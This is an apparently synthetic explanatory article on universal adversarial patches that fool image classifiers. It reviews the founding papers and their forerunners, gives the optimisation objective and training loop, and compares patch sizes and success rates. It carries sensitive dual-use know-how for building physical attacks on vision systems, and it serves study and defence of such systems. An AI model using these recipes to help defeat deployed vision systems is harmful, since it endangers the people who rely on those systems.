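# Universal adversarial patches against image classifiers

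## What is a universal adversarial patch?

A universal adversarial patch is a small printed or pasted image that makes an image classifier report a class the attacker chose, whatever else is in the scene. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The researchers photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a convolutional neural network that sorts images into a thousand categories, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

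This is a single pair of photographs, and the conditions favoured the attack because the group had optimised the sticker against five networks, including VGG16.

### Classifiers, scores and single labels

An image classifier takes a whole picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list. VGG16 and the other networks in the early work on patches learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose competition version has 1,000 classes, bananas and toasters among them. The last layer of such a network computes a raw score for every class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

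$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and researchers usually call that probability the confidence.

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a class's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same. If the sticker leaves the banana's logit unchanged but raises the toaster's to about 4.6 above it, softmax gives the toaster 99%, since $e^{4.6}$ is roughly 99. Brown and colleagues write that their patches make classifiers ignore the other items in a scene. That may be true, but the 99% alone does not establish it.

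The labelling of the training pictures adds to the competition. Brown and colleagues point out that a photograph often shows several things, but the classification task counts only one label as true. A picture of a banana and a toaster on a table can't be correctly labelled as both. They suspected that this makes the patch possible, because the network learns to pick out the most salient item, but other researchers soon disputed this explanation. They also expected that an object detector, which locates and labels each thing separately, would label the sticker a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture.

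### Adversarial examples

The sticker belongs to a wider family of inputs called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly. After someone adds a faint pattern, the network labels what looks like the same photograph "gibbon" with high confidence. The pattern has to be computed, because random noise causes far fewer errors even when it is much stronger.

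Definitions of the term vary in a way that matters for patches. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly in order to cause a misclassification. A bright sticker is not a slight modification. Wiyatno and colleagues ask only that the input be designed to cause a mistake while still resembling a valid input to a human, and the tabletop passes that test easily, since anyone can see a banana and a sticker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, keeps the older emphasis on similarity to the original in its vocabulary of attacks on machine learning. It also gives the general name for what the patch does. An evasion attack takes place after training, and the attacker alters the input and leaves the model and its training data alone. (An attacker who tampers with the training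 data is mounting a poisoning attack, which is a different subject.)

### Ways in which attacks differ

The oldest recipe changes every pixel a little. Write $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one. The attacker must respect a limit $\varepsilon$ on the largest change to any colour value, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ at 16 or below for most of their experiments, on a scale that runs to 255, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they see them at all. A patch attack drops this limit and restricts the area. The attacker chooses a mask $m$, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and builds

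$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\delta$ holds the colours of the patch. Inside the mask nothing of the original picture survives. Outside it nothing changes.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation fits only one picture, so an attacker who wants to alter another has to run the computation again, with access to the model. The attacker computes a universal perturbation once and can then apply it to many pictures, including ones not used to make it. "Universal" refers to images and does not imply that the pattern works on other networks, though some authors use the word for both. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), the second founding paper on patches, whose name stands for "localized and visible adversarial noise", describes patches that work across images and positions but only on the network they were made for.

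A targeted attack seeks $f(x') = y^*$ for a chosen class $y^*$, while an untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, $f(x') \ne y$, where $y$ is the true class. The difference is large on ImageNet, where many classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Making a classifier label a banana as a toaster is a much stronger result, so the success rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

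Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise a given score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not its parameters. White-box tests give the attacker a lot of knowledge, but they measure how a system performs in the worst case. They are also relevant to black-box attacks, because an image made to fool one network often fools another, a property called transfer. Brown and colleagues tried both settings, first making patches with access to the networks under attack, then making a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth.

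A digital attack changes pixel values directly in the file that the classifier receives. A physical attack changes something in the world, which a camera then captures under whatever lighting, angle and distance happen to apply. A physical attacker therefore cannot set individual pixels, and very small changes may not show up in the image.

### The forerunners

It was unclear whether adversarial changes survive printing and photographing until Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs with Inception v3, another ImageNet network. With the crudest attack and $\varepsilon = 16$, accuracy on the photographs was 36.4%, against 79.8% for photographs of the unaltered pictures. Subtler attacks worked poorly after printing. One that cut accuracy to 9.8% in digital form left it at 75.8% after printing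 and photographing, almost the same as for clean pictures. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) similarly reports, from printouts of only six images, that printing destroyed small digital perturbations unless the attack took printing and photographing into account from the start.

In the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) took the opposite approach in *Accessorize to a Crime*, changing only the pixels on a pair of eyeglass frames but changing them a lot. They printed the frames and wore them in front of face-recognition networks. Three of the researchers evaded recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates of about 88% for two of the wearers and 16% for the third. Each design was made for one wearer's face.

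The word "universal" comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016). They computed one nearly invisible pattern per network, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255, and added it to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The pattern changed the predicted label for 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on the network. The attack was untargeted, meaning the wrong label was not chosen in advance. It also had to cover the whole image, which is easy to do in an image file but hard to do in a physical scene.

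In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. A road-sign classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they shot from a moving car. The researchers had trained the road-sign classifiers themselves and did not use them to steer a car. In a side experiment, they made Inception v3 label a microwave "phone" by adding a single sticker. The sticker differed from a universal patch mainly in that they had computed it for that particular microwave.

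The smallest region an attack can change is a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searched 32-by-32-pixel pictures for one pixel whose change in colour would alter the label. The attack succeeded on 68.36% of pictures from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added distortions that its publisher never fully documented. On the original test set it succeeded on between 22.6% and 35.2%, depending on the network. Brown and colleagues describe it as a white-box attack that fools the majority of images, but the search used only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients, and it fooled a minority of the original test images. They are right, though, that a pixel chosen for one small picture, with any wrong label counting as success, is far easier to find than a patch that has to work everywhere.

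| Attack | What changes | Works on | Aim | Access to the model | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | every pixel, slightly | one image | both | white-box, plus a black-box phone demo | photographs of printouts |
| Sharif and colleagues | eyeglass frames, strongly | one wearer | both | mostly white-box | frames worn on the face |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | every pixel, slightly | most images | untargeted | white-box, with some transfer | mainly digital |
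| Eykholt and colleagues | stickers on an object | one object | targeted | white-box | real signs, also from a car |
| Su and colleagues | one pixel, without limit | one image | both | black-box | digital |
| Brown and colleagues | one patch, without limit | images in general | targeted | both | digital, plus a printed sticker |
| Karmon and colleagues | one patch, without limit | images in general | targeted | white-box | digital |

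### What the patch added

Every property of the toaster sticker had a precedent by late 2017, but nobody had combined them. The maker of the eyeglasses had to know the wearer, and the maker of the stop-sign stickers had to know the sign. The maker of a universal patch doesn't need to know anything about the scene, so the maker and the user can be different people. Brown and colleagues point out that someone can compute a patch once and post it on the internet for anyone with a colour printer to use, and they included one in their appendix for readers to try. They also say that the attacker doesn't need to know the type of classifier. That claim rests on their black-box tests, because the tabletop photographs tested VGG16, one of the networks used to make the sticker.

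Brown and colleagues also stopped trying to hide the attack. Sharif and colleagues had argued that an attack is most dangerous when bystanders, or guards watching the camera feed, notice nothing and the attacker can plausibly deny having done anything. Brown and colleagues answered that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who notice a strange sticker may take it for art. How much hiding matters therefore depends on whether anyone is watching the particular system. Their argument exposed a gap in the defences of the time, most of which aimed to resist small changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who does not mind being seen has no reason to keep the changes small.

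Karmon and colleagues, at Bar-Ilan University and DeepMind, developed a very similar patch to find the blind spots of a good classifier. They describe their paper as complementary to the one by Brown and colleagues, and say they "do not attempt to produce a physical attack". They kept their patch off the main object in the picture, so hiding the object cannot explain a changed label. A mistake is not very surprising when eyeglasses cover the area around the eyes, which holds much of a face's identity, or when stickers disturb the shapes that define a stop sign. Brown and colleagues placed their patch at random because they wanted a sticker that would work wherever it landed.

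These different purposes lead to different patches. A patch for the physical world must work when turned, resized and printed, so it ends up fairly large. Without those demands, Karmon and colleagues could use patches covering about 2% of the image. In one set of experiments, they even let pixel values go beyond what any image file or printer can represent, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Such a patch could not be printed as a sticker, but it is a legitimate way to probe the network. Later papers sometimes confuse the two kinds of patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), which credits Brown and colleagues with the first universal patches, lists LaVAN among the studies that printed patches to fool real-world systems. Karmon and colleagues printed nothing, and measured their success rates on digital images fed directly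 to one network, Inception v3.

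## How is a patch made that works in any scene?

Making a universal patch is like training a neural network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change. The attacker pastes a patch into many pictures, measures how strongly the classifier favours the target class, and adjusts the patch to raise that measurement. Brown et al. and Karmon et al. both used this method, with slightly different formulas.

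### The patch operator and the objective

With a fixed mask, the formula $x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$ puts one patch in one place. For a sticker that may land anywhere, Brown and colleagues define a patch application operator, written $A(p, x, l, t)$. Here $p$ is the patch, a grid of colour values and the only thing the attacker may change. The image is $x$, the patch's location in the image is $l$, and $t$ is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator applies $t$ to the patch, places the result at $l$ and returns the finished picture. Wiyatno and colleagues write it out with a binary mask, which in simplified form gives

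$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - m_{l,t}) \odot x + m_{l,t} \odot p_{l,t}$$

where $p_{l,t}$ is the patch after turning, resizing and moving. The mask $m_{l,t}$ has gone through the same changes, so it equals 1 exactly where the patch now lies.

The attacker then looks for the patch

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} J(p), \qquad J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, l,\, t} \left[ \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid x') \right], \qquad x' = A(p, x, l, t)$$

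$\Pr(\hat{y} \mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class $\hat{y}$ when it receives the patched picture $x'$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of a training image, a location and a transformation, and $\arg\max$ picks the patch with the highest average, $J(p)$. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, still gives the same objective.

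The logarithm favors a patch that works moderately well on every picture over one that works very well on some and fails on others. Suppose one patch gives the target class 99% on half of the pictures and 0.01% on the other half, while another gives it 50% on every picture. The average probabilities are almost equal, at 49.5% and 50%, but the average logarithms are about −4.6 and −0.7, so the second patch scores much higher.

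Brown and colleagues took the averaging from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which introduced it as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Earlier attacks computed a change for one exact view of a picture, and a small shift in viewpoint often undid it. EOT optimises the average over a chosen distribution of views. In a digital test on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, Inception v3 classified an average of 96.4% of randomly transformed views as the target. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle that the network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Each of these attacks was made for a single image or object, and Brown and colleagues added the average over images.

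### One training step

The optimisation repeats the same short cycle many times:

1. The attacker draws a random training image, a random location and a random transformation.
2. The operator $A$ pastes the current patch into the image.
3. The classifier processes the patched picture, and the attacker reads off the log-probability of the target class.
4. The attacker computes the gradient of that number with respect to the patch's pixels, and leaves the background and the network's weights alone.
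5. Each pixel of the patch moves a small distance in the direction that raises the number.
6. The attacker clips any colour value that has left the valid range and starts again with new draws.

Step 4 works because pasting is a simple arithmetic operation. If the patch is neither turned nor resized, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{p} \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid x') = m \odot \nabla_{x'} \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

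The mask is 0 outside the patch, so the background receives no update. Rotation and resizing add little difficulty, because each pixel of the rotated or resized patch is a weighted mix of a few original patch pixels, and the gradient flows back through the same weights.

Researchers estimate the gradient of the objective from random draws, because there are too many combinations of image, location and angle to compute the full average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a few draws give a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Researchers differ in how many draws they use per update. Karmon and colleagues use one image and one location. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic-sign classifiers, averages the gradients over several sampled transformations. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views for their 3D objects,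 but rendering new views was so slow that they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

Brown, Mané and colleagues released a notebook, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, with details that their paper omits. They start from a uniform grey, circular patch. At each step they scale the patch to between a tenth and the full width of the picture, turn it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, and place it anywhere inside the frame. According to a comment in the code, a very wide range of sizes worked well in practice. They run 500 steps per network. They clip the patched picture just before it enters the classifier, whereas Karmon and colleagues clip the patch after each update.

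### Why changing the background makes the patch universal

If an attacker optimises a patch on only one picture, it may raise the target score only next to that picture's colours and edges. If the attacker uses a new picture at every step, the adjustments specific to each background point in different directions and largely cancel out, while those that help on nearly every background add up.

Karmon and colleagues first made patches that were each designed for a single image and a single location near a corner. The patches were 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299. They allowed up to 10,000 iterations and counted an attempt as successful if Inception v3 assigned the target class at least 90% confidence. Most attempts succeeded, but they report inconsistent figures, with 79% of 110 attempts in one passage and 75 of 100 in another.

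These patches were brittle. When one was shifted by a single pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. The optimisation had never tested the patch in any other position, which helps explain this failure. Moving a patch to another picture also failed unless a border of the original picture, about 25% of the pixels on each side, moved with it. This suggests that the pattern worked only in combination with its surroundings.

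Karmon and colleagues then drew a random image from a set of 100, and a random location, at every iteration. The resulting patches worked on images outside that set and in many positions. This comparison changes both the image and the location, so it can't show how much each contributed. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which already work across images, were not inherently robust to transformation. Averaging over images therefore seems to make a patch independent of the scene, while averaging over locations and transformations makes it independent of the placement.

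The number of training images varies a lot between studies. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, used only 20 images per patch, each from a different class and none from the target class. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of patches against networks that process an image as a sequence of small tiles, used 5,000 images as a compromise between variety and the amount of computation. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) made its universal patches by optimizing the loss summed over all training images, processed in small batches.

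### The loss of Karmon and colleagues

Karmon and colleagues use the mask formula $(1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$ in their main equation and algorithm, but their running text has a minus sign before $m \odot \delta$. The plus must be right, because they want the noise to replace the covered pixels, and a minus sign would paste in the patch's negative.

Their objective is a difference between two logits:

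$$\arg\max_{\delta} \left[ M(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') - M(y_{\text{source}} \mid x') \right]$$

$M(y \mid x')$ is the logit of class $y$ for the patched picture, and the source class is the class the network predicts for the clean picture. Each step raises the target class's logit and lowers the source class's.

Their stated reason for using logits is that this "decouples the outputs for the different classes, and speeds up convergence". The softmax formula shows what the decoupling amounts to. If $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability, then for the target class $t$

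$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

With the objective of Brown and colleagues, the push on each logit depends on the scores of all classes and shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. When the toaster's probability is 99%, the push on its logit is 0.01. With the logit difference, the pushes on the two logits stay at +1 and −1 throughout.

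The log-probability and the logit difference start out almost alike as objectives. On a picture that the network labels "banana" with 97% probability, the log-probability pushes the toaster's logit up with a weight close to 1 and the banana's down with a weight of 0.97. The objectives differ more if the patch makes the network predict a third class, such as "slug". The log-probability then automatically pushes the slug's logit down, while the logit difference keeps pushing down the banana's.

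The algorithm that Karmon and colleagues print deals with this by lowering whichever class currently scores highest, instead of the source class named in the equation. Taken literally, it stops updating on a picture once the target itself ranks first, because the two terms cancel, even if the target is still far below 90%. The printed update also subtracts the gradient when it should add it, since the aim is to maximise. Anyone reproducing the method has to resolve both problems first.

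Because the pushes never fade, the optimisation needs a rule for stopping. For a single image, Karmon and colleagues stop as soon as the target's probability reaches the desired level. For a universal patch, they wait until the probability has been at least 0.9 in 30 consecutive iterations, since the next image may be harder. This test is looser than it appears, because a patch that passed on only nine draws in ten would still produce a run of 30 after about 226 iterations on average, even if it never improved. The rule also uses only the training images, so the researchers needed a separate set of 100 images to test whether a patch was universal.

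Karmon and colleagues ran the whole procedure in two versions. Inception v3 receives colours as numbers between 0 and 1. For an image-domain patch, they clipped the values back into this range after every step. For a network-domain patch, they skipped the clipping, so the values could grow without limit, which made the attack stronger. On the 100 unseen images, network-domain patches made the target the top class in 89% of trials, against 74.1% for image-domain patches of the same size. The researchers had to rescale the network-domain patches to print them in the paper, so the printed patterns differ from the ones that fooled the network.

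### How much variation to allow for

A patch that must do more than fool one network usually has to be larger, works less well, or takes more computing time to make. The attacker's most basic choice is the range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues warn that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. Brown and colleagues accordingly tell readers to keep their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, which is consistent with the 22.5 degrees of rotation in the notebook.

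| Source | Rotation | Size | Other variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 times | position, brightness, noise |
| Brown and colleagues, notebook | ±22.5° | 0.1 to 1.0 of the image's width | any position inside the frame |
| Pintor and colleagues | ±22.5° | fixed | position, up to 68 pixels from the centre |
| *The Outline of Deception* | ±15° | 0.9 to 1.1 times | brightness, contrast |
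| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 times | shear, brightness, contrast, noise |

None of these ranges covers a sticker that someone has put on sideways. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a larger set of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. For example, withstanding rotation of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than withstanding rotation, movement and resizing together. They also point out that nothing can withstand a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. A patch's colours are already unrestricted, so to withstand wider ranges its maker has to make it larger, as Brown and colleagues did.

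### One network or several

The simplest choice is to optimise the patch on the network under attack. Brown and colleagues did this, and also optimised a single patch jointly on five networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), scoring it by its average success over all five. For the black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

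Ensemble training extends the averaging from images to networks. Pintor and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{A}} \Big[ \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_k(x_j \oplus \mathbf{A}\delta, \, y_t) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the classification error of network $k$, measured against the target class $y_t$, and the sums run over all the networks and all the training images $x_j$. $\mathbf{A}$ is a random rotation and shift of the patch $\delta$, and $\oplus$ pastes the result into the image. With the usual error measure, cross-entropy, minimising the error is the same as maximising the log-probability. Pintor and colleagues add up the gradients from all their networks before they update the patch. In their notebook, Brown and colleagues update the patch once on each network in turn.

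The extra computation grows with the number of networks. Pintor and colleagues used three networks, 20 images and 5,000 passes through the images, or 300,000 forward and backward computations for each patch. That is acceptable for an attacker who needs one patch but slow for a researcher who wants to test many classifiers, so the team published ten finished patches.

The attacker needs the weights of every network in the ensemble, but the networks can be public. Pintor and colleagues downloaded theirs from a standard software library. Using an ensemble makes the patch more likely to work on networks the attacker has never examined, but doesn't guarantee it. In their 2022 tests, the patches succeeded most often on the three ensemble networks and less often on other ordinarily trained ones. On networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the patches almost never produced the target class,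 although they still caused errors.

### Disguise and smoothing

A plain optimised patch is conspicuous. Brown and colleagues describe two ways of making one look more innocent. The first is a hard limit, $\|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \epsilon$, which forbids any colour value to stray further than $\epsilon$ from a chosen starting picture. In their experiments, however, they used something softer. They minimised the overall distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern while also maximising the target's probability, and they applied a mask in the shape of a peace sign. In the notebook the distance is a penalty with an adjustable weight:

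$$\text{loss} = -\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)) + \alpha \, \|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_2^2$$

The hard limit caps the change to every pixel at the same small amount, while the penalty allows a few pixels to change a lot if that helps the attack enough. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the patch closer to tie-dye but limits how much it can change to fool the network.

The peace sign also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to control. The notebook can either paint the sign over the patch, which covers some of the attacker's pixels, or cut the patch to the sign's shape, which lets the background show through everywhere else. Brown and colleagues report that the disguised patches remained largely effective. Karmon and colleagues, discussing the same results, say that a disguised patch needed to cover about 35% of the image to be about as successful as a plain patch covering about 10%.

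Some later work uses "disguised" differently. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) describes patches made with an image generator, and counts a patch as disguised if the network, shown the patch alone, does not assign it to the target class. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues wanted to help people understand the network's mistakes rather than to get a sticker past a guard. They penalised patches that resembled the target class, and for some of their methods a better disguise meant a weaker attack.

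Many researchers also add a penalty on roughness, called total variation. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, traces its use in physical attacks to Sharif and colleagues, the makers of the adversarial eyeglasses, who borrowed it from earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi. The penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{a_{i,j}^2 + b_{i,j}^2}$$

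Here $a_{i,j} = p_{i,j} - p_{i+1,j}$ and $b_{i,j} = p_{i,j} - p_{i,j+1}$ are the differences between a pixel and the next one along each of the patch's two axes.

Without a smoothness penalty, optimised patterns tend to look like coloured static, whereas natural images change gradually from one pixel to the next. Smoother patterns are also easier to print. Sharif and colleagues added a separate penalty for colours their printer could not reproduce.

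The objective in Brown and colleagues' 2017 attack has no total-variation term. When Casper and colleagues re-ran the method as a baseline, they added one and started from a generated picture. Their baseline is therefore not an exact copy of the 2017 attack, and its poor results are weaker evidence about the original than the label "Brown et al." suggests.

The right amount of smoothing is found by trial and error. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) varied the weight of the smoothing penalty for patches against an object detector rather than a classifier. Without smoothing, the attack scored 33% or 37%, depending on the test condition. The best results came at weights of 1.0 and 2.5. Beyond that the attack weakened, and at a weight of 40 the patch was almost a single colour. This happens because a uniform patch has a total variation of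 zero, so a heavily weighted penalty pushes the patch towards one colour.

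## How large must the patch be?

A patch that has to work on any picture, anywhere in the frame and at several angles must cover about 10% of the image to succeed 90% of the time. That estimate comes from 2017 experiments by Brown and colleagues. In 2018 Karmon and colleagues reached a lower but still high success rate with a patch covering about 2% of the image, because their patch had to meet fewer requirements. More recent attacks that compute a separate patch for each picture have succeeded more than 90% of the time with patches covering about 4% of the image.

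### Coverage in pixels

Researchers usually give a patch's size as coverage, the share of the image's pixels that the patch replaces. A bare pixel count is hard to interpret because networks take inputs of different sizes. The patch of Karmon and colleagues is 42 pixels wide, and Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299, so the coverage is

$$\frac{42^2}{299^2} = \frac{1764}{89401} \approx 1.97\%$$

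A square patch 42 pixels wide covers 3.5% of a 224 by 224 image, the input size for many networks. Photographs are usually shrunk before they reach the network, which reduces the patch's width in pixels but not the share of the picture it covers. For example, a square sticker 400 pixels wide in a 4,000 by 4,000 photograph is only about 22 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 input, but it still covers 1% of the picture. Cropping increases the share if it removes background and leaves the sticker.

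An input of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, which gives these conversions:

| Coverage | Pixels | Side of a square patch | Share of the image's width | Diameter of a round patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 502 | 22 | 10% | 25 |
| 2% | 1,004 | 32 | 14% | 36 |
| 5% | 2,509 | 50 | 22% | 57 |
| 10% | 5,018 | 71 | 32% | 80 |

A patch looks larger than its coverage suggests because area grows with the square of the width. A square patch covering 10% of an image is nearly a third as wide as the image. Tests of provable defences tend to use small patches. *CertMask* (2025), for example, used squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image on ImageNet.

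Converting a patch's dimensions to a percentage of the image area is easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports that a 10-by-10 patch covers barely 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%, a tenth of the reported figure.

### The curves of Brown and colleagues

Brown and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate grows with patch size. At each size, they pasted a patch into 400 randomly chosen test images, at a random location in each, and counted how often the attack succeeded. They plotted the results for single-network, five-network, black-box and disguised patches. A picture of a toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimised patches.

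With 400 images per point, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points at a measured success rate of 90% and about 5 at 50%. This is precise enough to show roughly how large a patch must be, but not to distinguish two methods whose curves are close. The margin also doesn't account for variation between target classes.

The paper shows the curves without giving numbers. Karmon and colleagues read off the plots that a white-box patch must cover 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, or 35% if it is disguised. In a 224-pixel input, 35% is a square 133 pixels wide, more than half the image's width.

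The caption describes the scale on the axis as a fraction of "the size of the image", which could mean its width or its area. Karmon and colleagues took it to mean area. That is probably right, because Brown and colleagues give the size of the one-pixel attack as a share of the pixels (1 in 1,024, or 0.1%) when they compare it with their patches.

Brown and colleagues count the black-box setting among the reasons their patches must be much larger than one pixel, but Karmon and colleagues give no figures from the black-box curve. When Brown and colleagues tried the printed sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the frame. The test involved both an unknown network and a camera, so it cannot show which of the two made the larger size necessary.

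### What counts as success

Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target classes and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 images that had played no part in making it. That gives 1,400 trials for image-domain patches and 1,400 for network-domain patches. They reported the outcome under three criteria:

| Criterion | Image-domain patch | Network-domain patch |
|---|---|---|
| Target class has at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 43% |
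| Target class ranks first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Any class except the original ranks first | 78.9% | 100% |

The image-domain patch, the only kind an image file can hold, succeeded in 28%, 74% or 79% of trials, depending on the criterion. In almost half of the trials, the target ranked first but with less than 90% confidence. Karmon and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack fools the network "with very high success rates", which fits the lower rows of the table better than the top one.

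The table also shows that when an image-domain patch changed the label, the new label was the target about 94% of the time.

Using one patch on many images seems to reduce mainly the classifier's confidence in the target, at least for network-domain patches. When the researchers fitted each patch to a single image and position, the target met the strictest criterion, 90% confidence, in 79% of attempts and ranked first in 91%. With universal patches, the target ranked first almost as often, in 89% of trials, but reached 90% confidence in only 43%. Part of that drop comes from the method, since the researchers kept optimising each single-image patch until it passed 90% or ran out of iterations.

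The success rate of a patch on a network it was not made for can depend heavily on whether success means producing the target class or any wrong label. In 2022 Pintor and colleagues tested their 50-by-50 patches, which cover 4.98% of a 224-by-224 image, on Inception v3, a network they had not used to make them. The target class ranked first in 10.6% of the patched images, among the top five in 31.7% and among the top ten in 42.6%. The network's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.2%, so at least 40% of the images it had classified correctly now got a wrong label.

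An untargeted success rate, which counts any wrong label, can make a patch look stronger than it is. Even a random patch in the same place would cause some errors by hiding part of the image, and the rate includes such errors unless researchers subtract them. A high targeted success rate is harder to explain this way, because hiding part of a banana doesn't make "toaster" a particularly likely label.

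### Why 2% and 10% do not contradict each other

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a 2022 survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues, describes the patch of Karmon and colleagues as smaller than that of Brown and colleagues but similarly effective. The published figures only partly support this. Karmon and colleagues' image-domain patches, which covered 2% of the image, made the target class rank first in 74.1% of trials, compared with about 90% for Brown and colleagues' 10% patches. Brown and colleagues report a "win rate" without defining it, but for a targeted patch it presumably means that the target ranked first. Karmon and colleagues' network-domain patches reached 89%, but only with colour values outside the valid range.

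Some of the extra area therefore raises the success rate, and the last few points require much more area. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, measured this with patches designed to be hard to see, each computed for one picture and one chosen location. They used "toaster" as the target and tested 1,000 ImageNet images that the network, Swin Transformer Base, had classified correctly. This network processes a picture as a grid of small tiles. Patches covering 2% of the picture succeeded on 72.2% of the images, and patches covering 4% succeeded on 90.7%. Increasing the area from 4% to 10% added only 7.4 points.

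Brown and colleagues' patches also had to work when rotated or resized, which Karmon and colleagues' did not. The range of sizes in the 2017 notebook is especially wide. If the notebook draws the patch's width evenly between its two limits, half of the training draws are wider than 55% of the picture's width, and a round patch of that width covers about 24% of the picture's area. A patch optimised only to cover 10% of the area would probably do better at that size than one trained across the whole range.

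The number of networks may also matter, since one patch for five networks needs a pattern that all five respond to. But the ensemble cannot be the whole explanation, because the white-box experiments also included a patch made for just one network, and Karmon and colleagues do not specify which white-box curve they read.

More optimisation steps can partly compensate for a smaller patch. At 6% coverage, Dutta and Zhang raised the success rate from 86.0% to 98.6% by increasing the optimisation steps from 500 to 3,500. That is slightly better than the 98.1% they got from a 10% patch after 1,000 steps. The two founding papers also used different rules for when to stop optimising.

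The two attacks differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. The loss function is probably not the main factor. Dutta and Zhang ran both attacks as baselines on four networks, with patches of 84 by 84 pixels, which cover 14% of the image. The method of Brown and colleagues succeeded on 97.9% to 100% of the images, and that of Karmon and colleagues on 93.6% to 100%. Neither was consistently better. Almost any attack works at that size, though, and the two could still differ with patches that cover 2% of the image.

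### Other measurements

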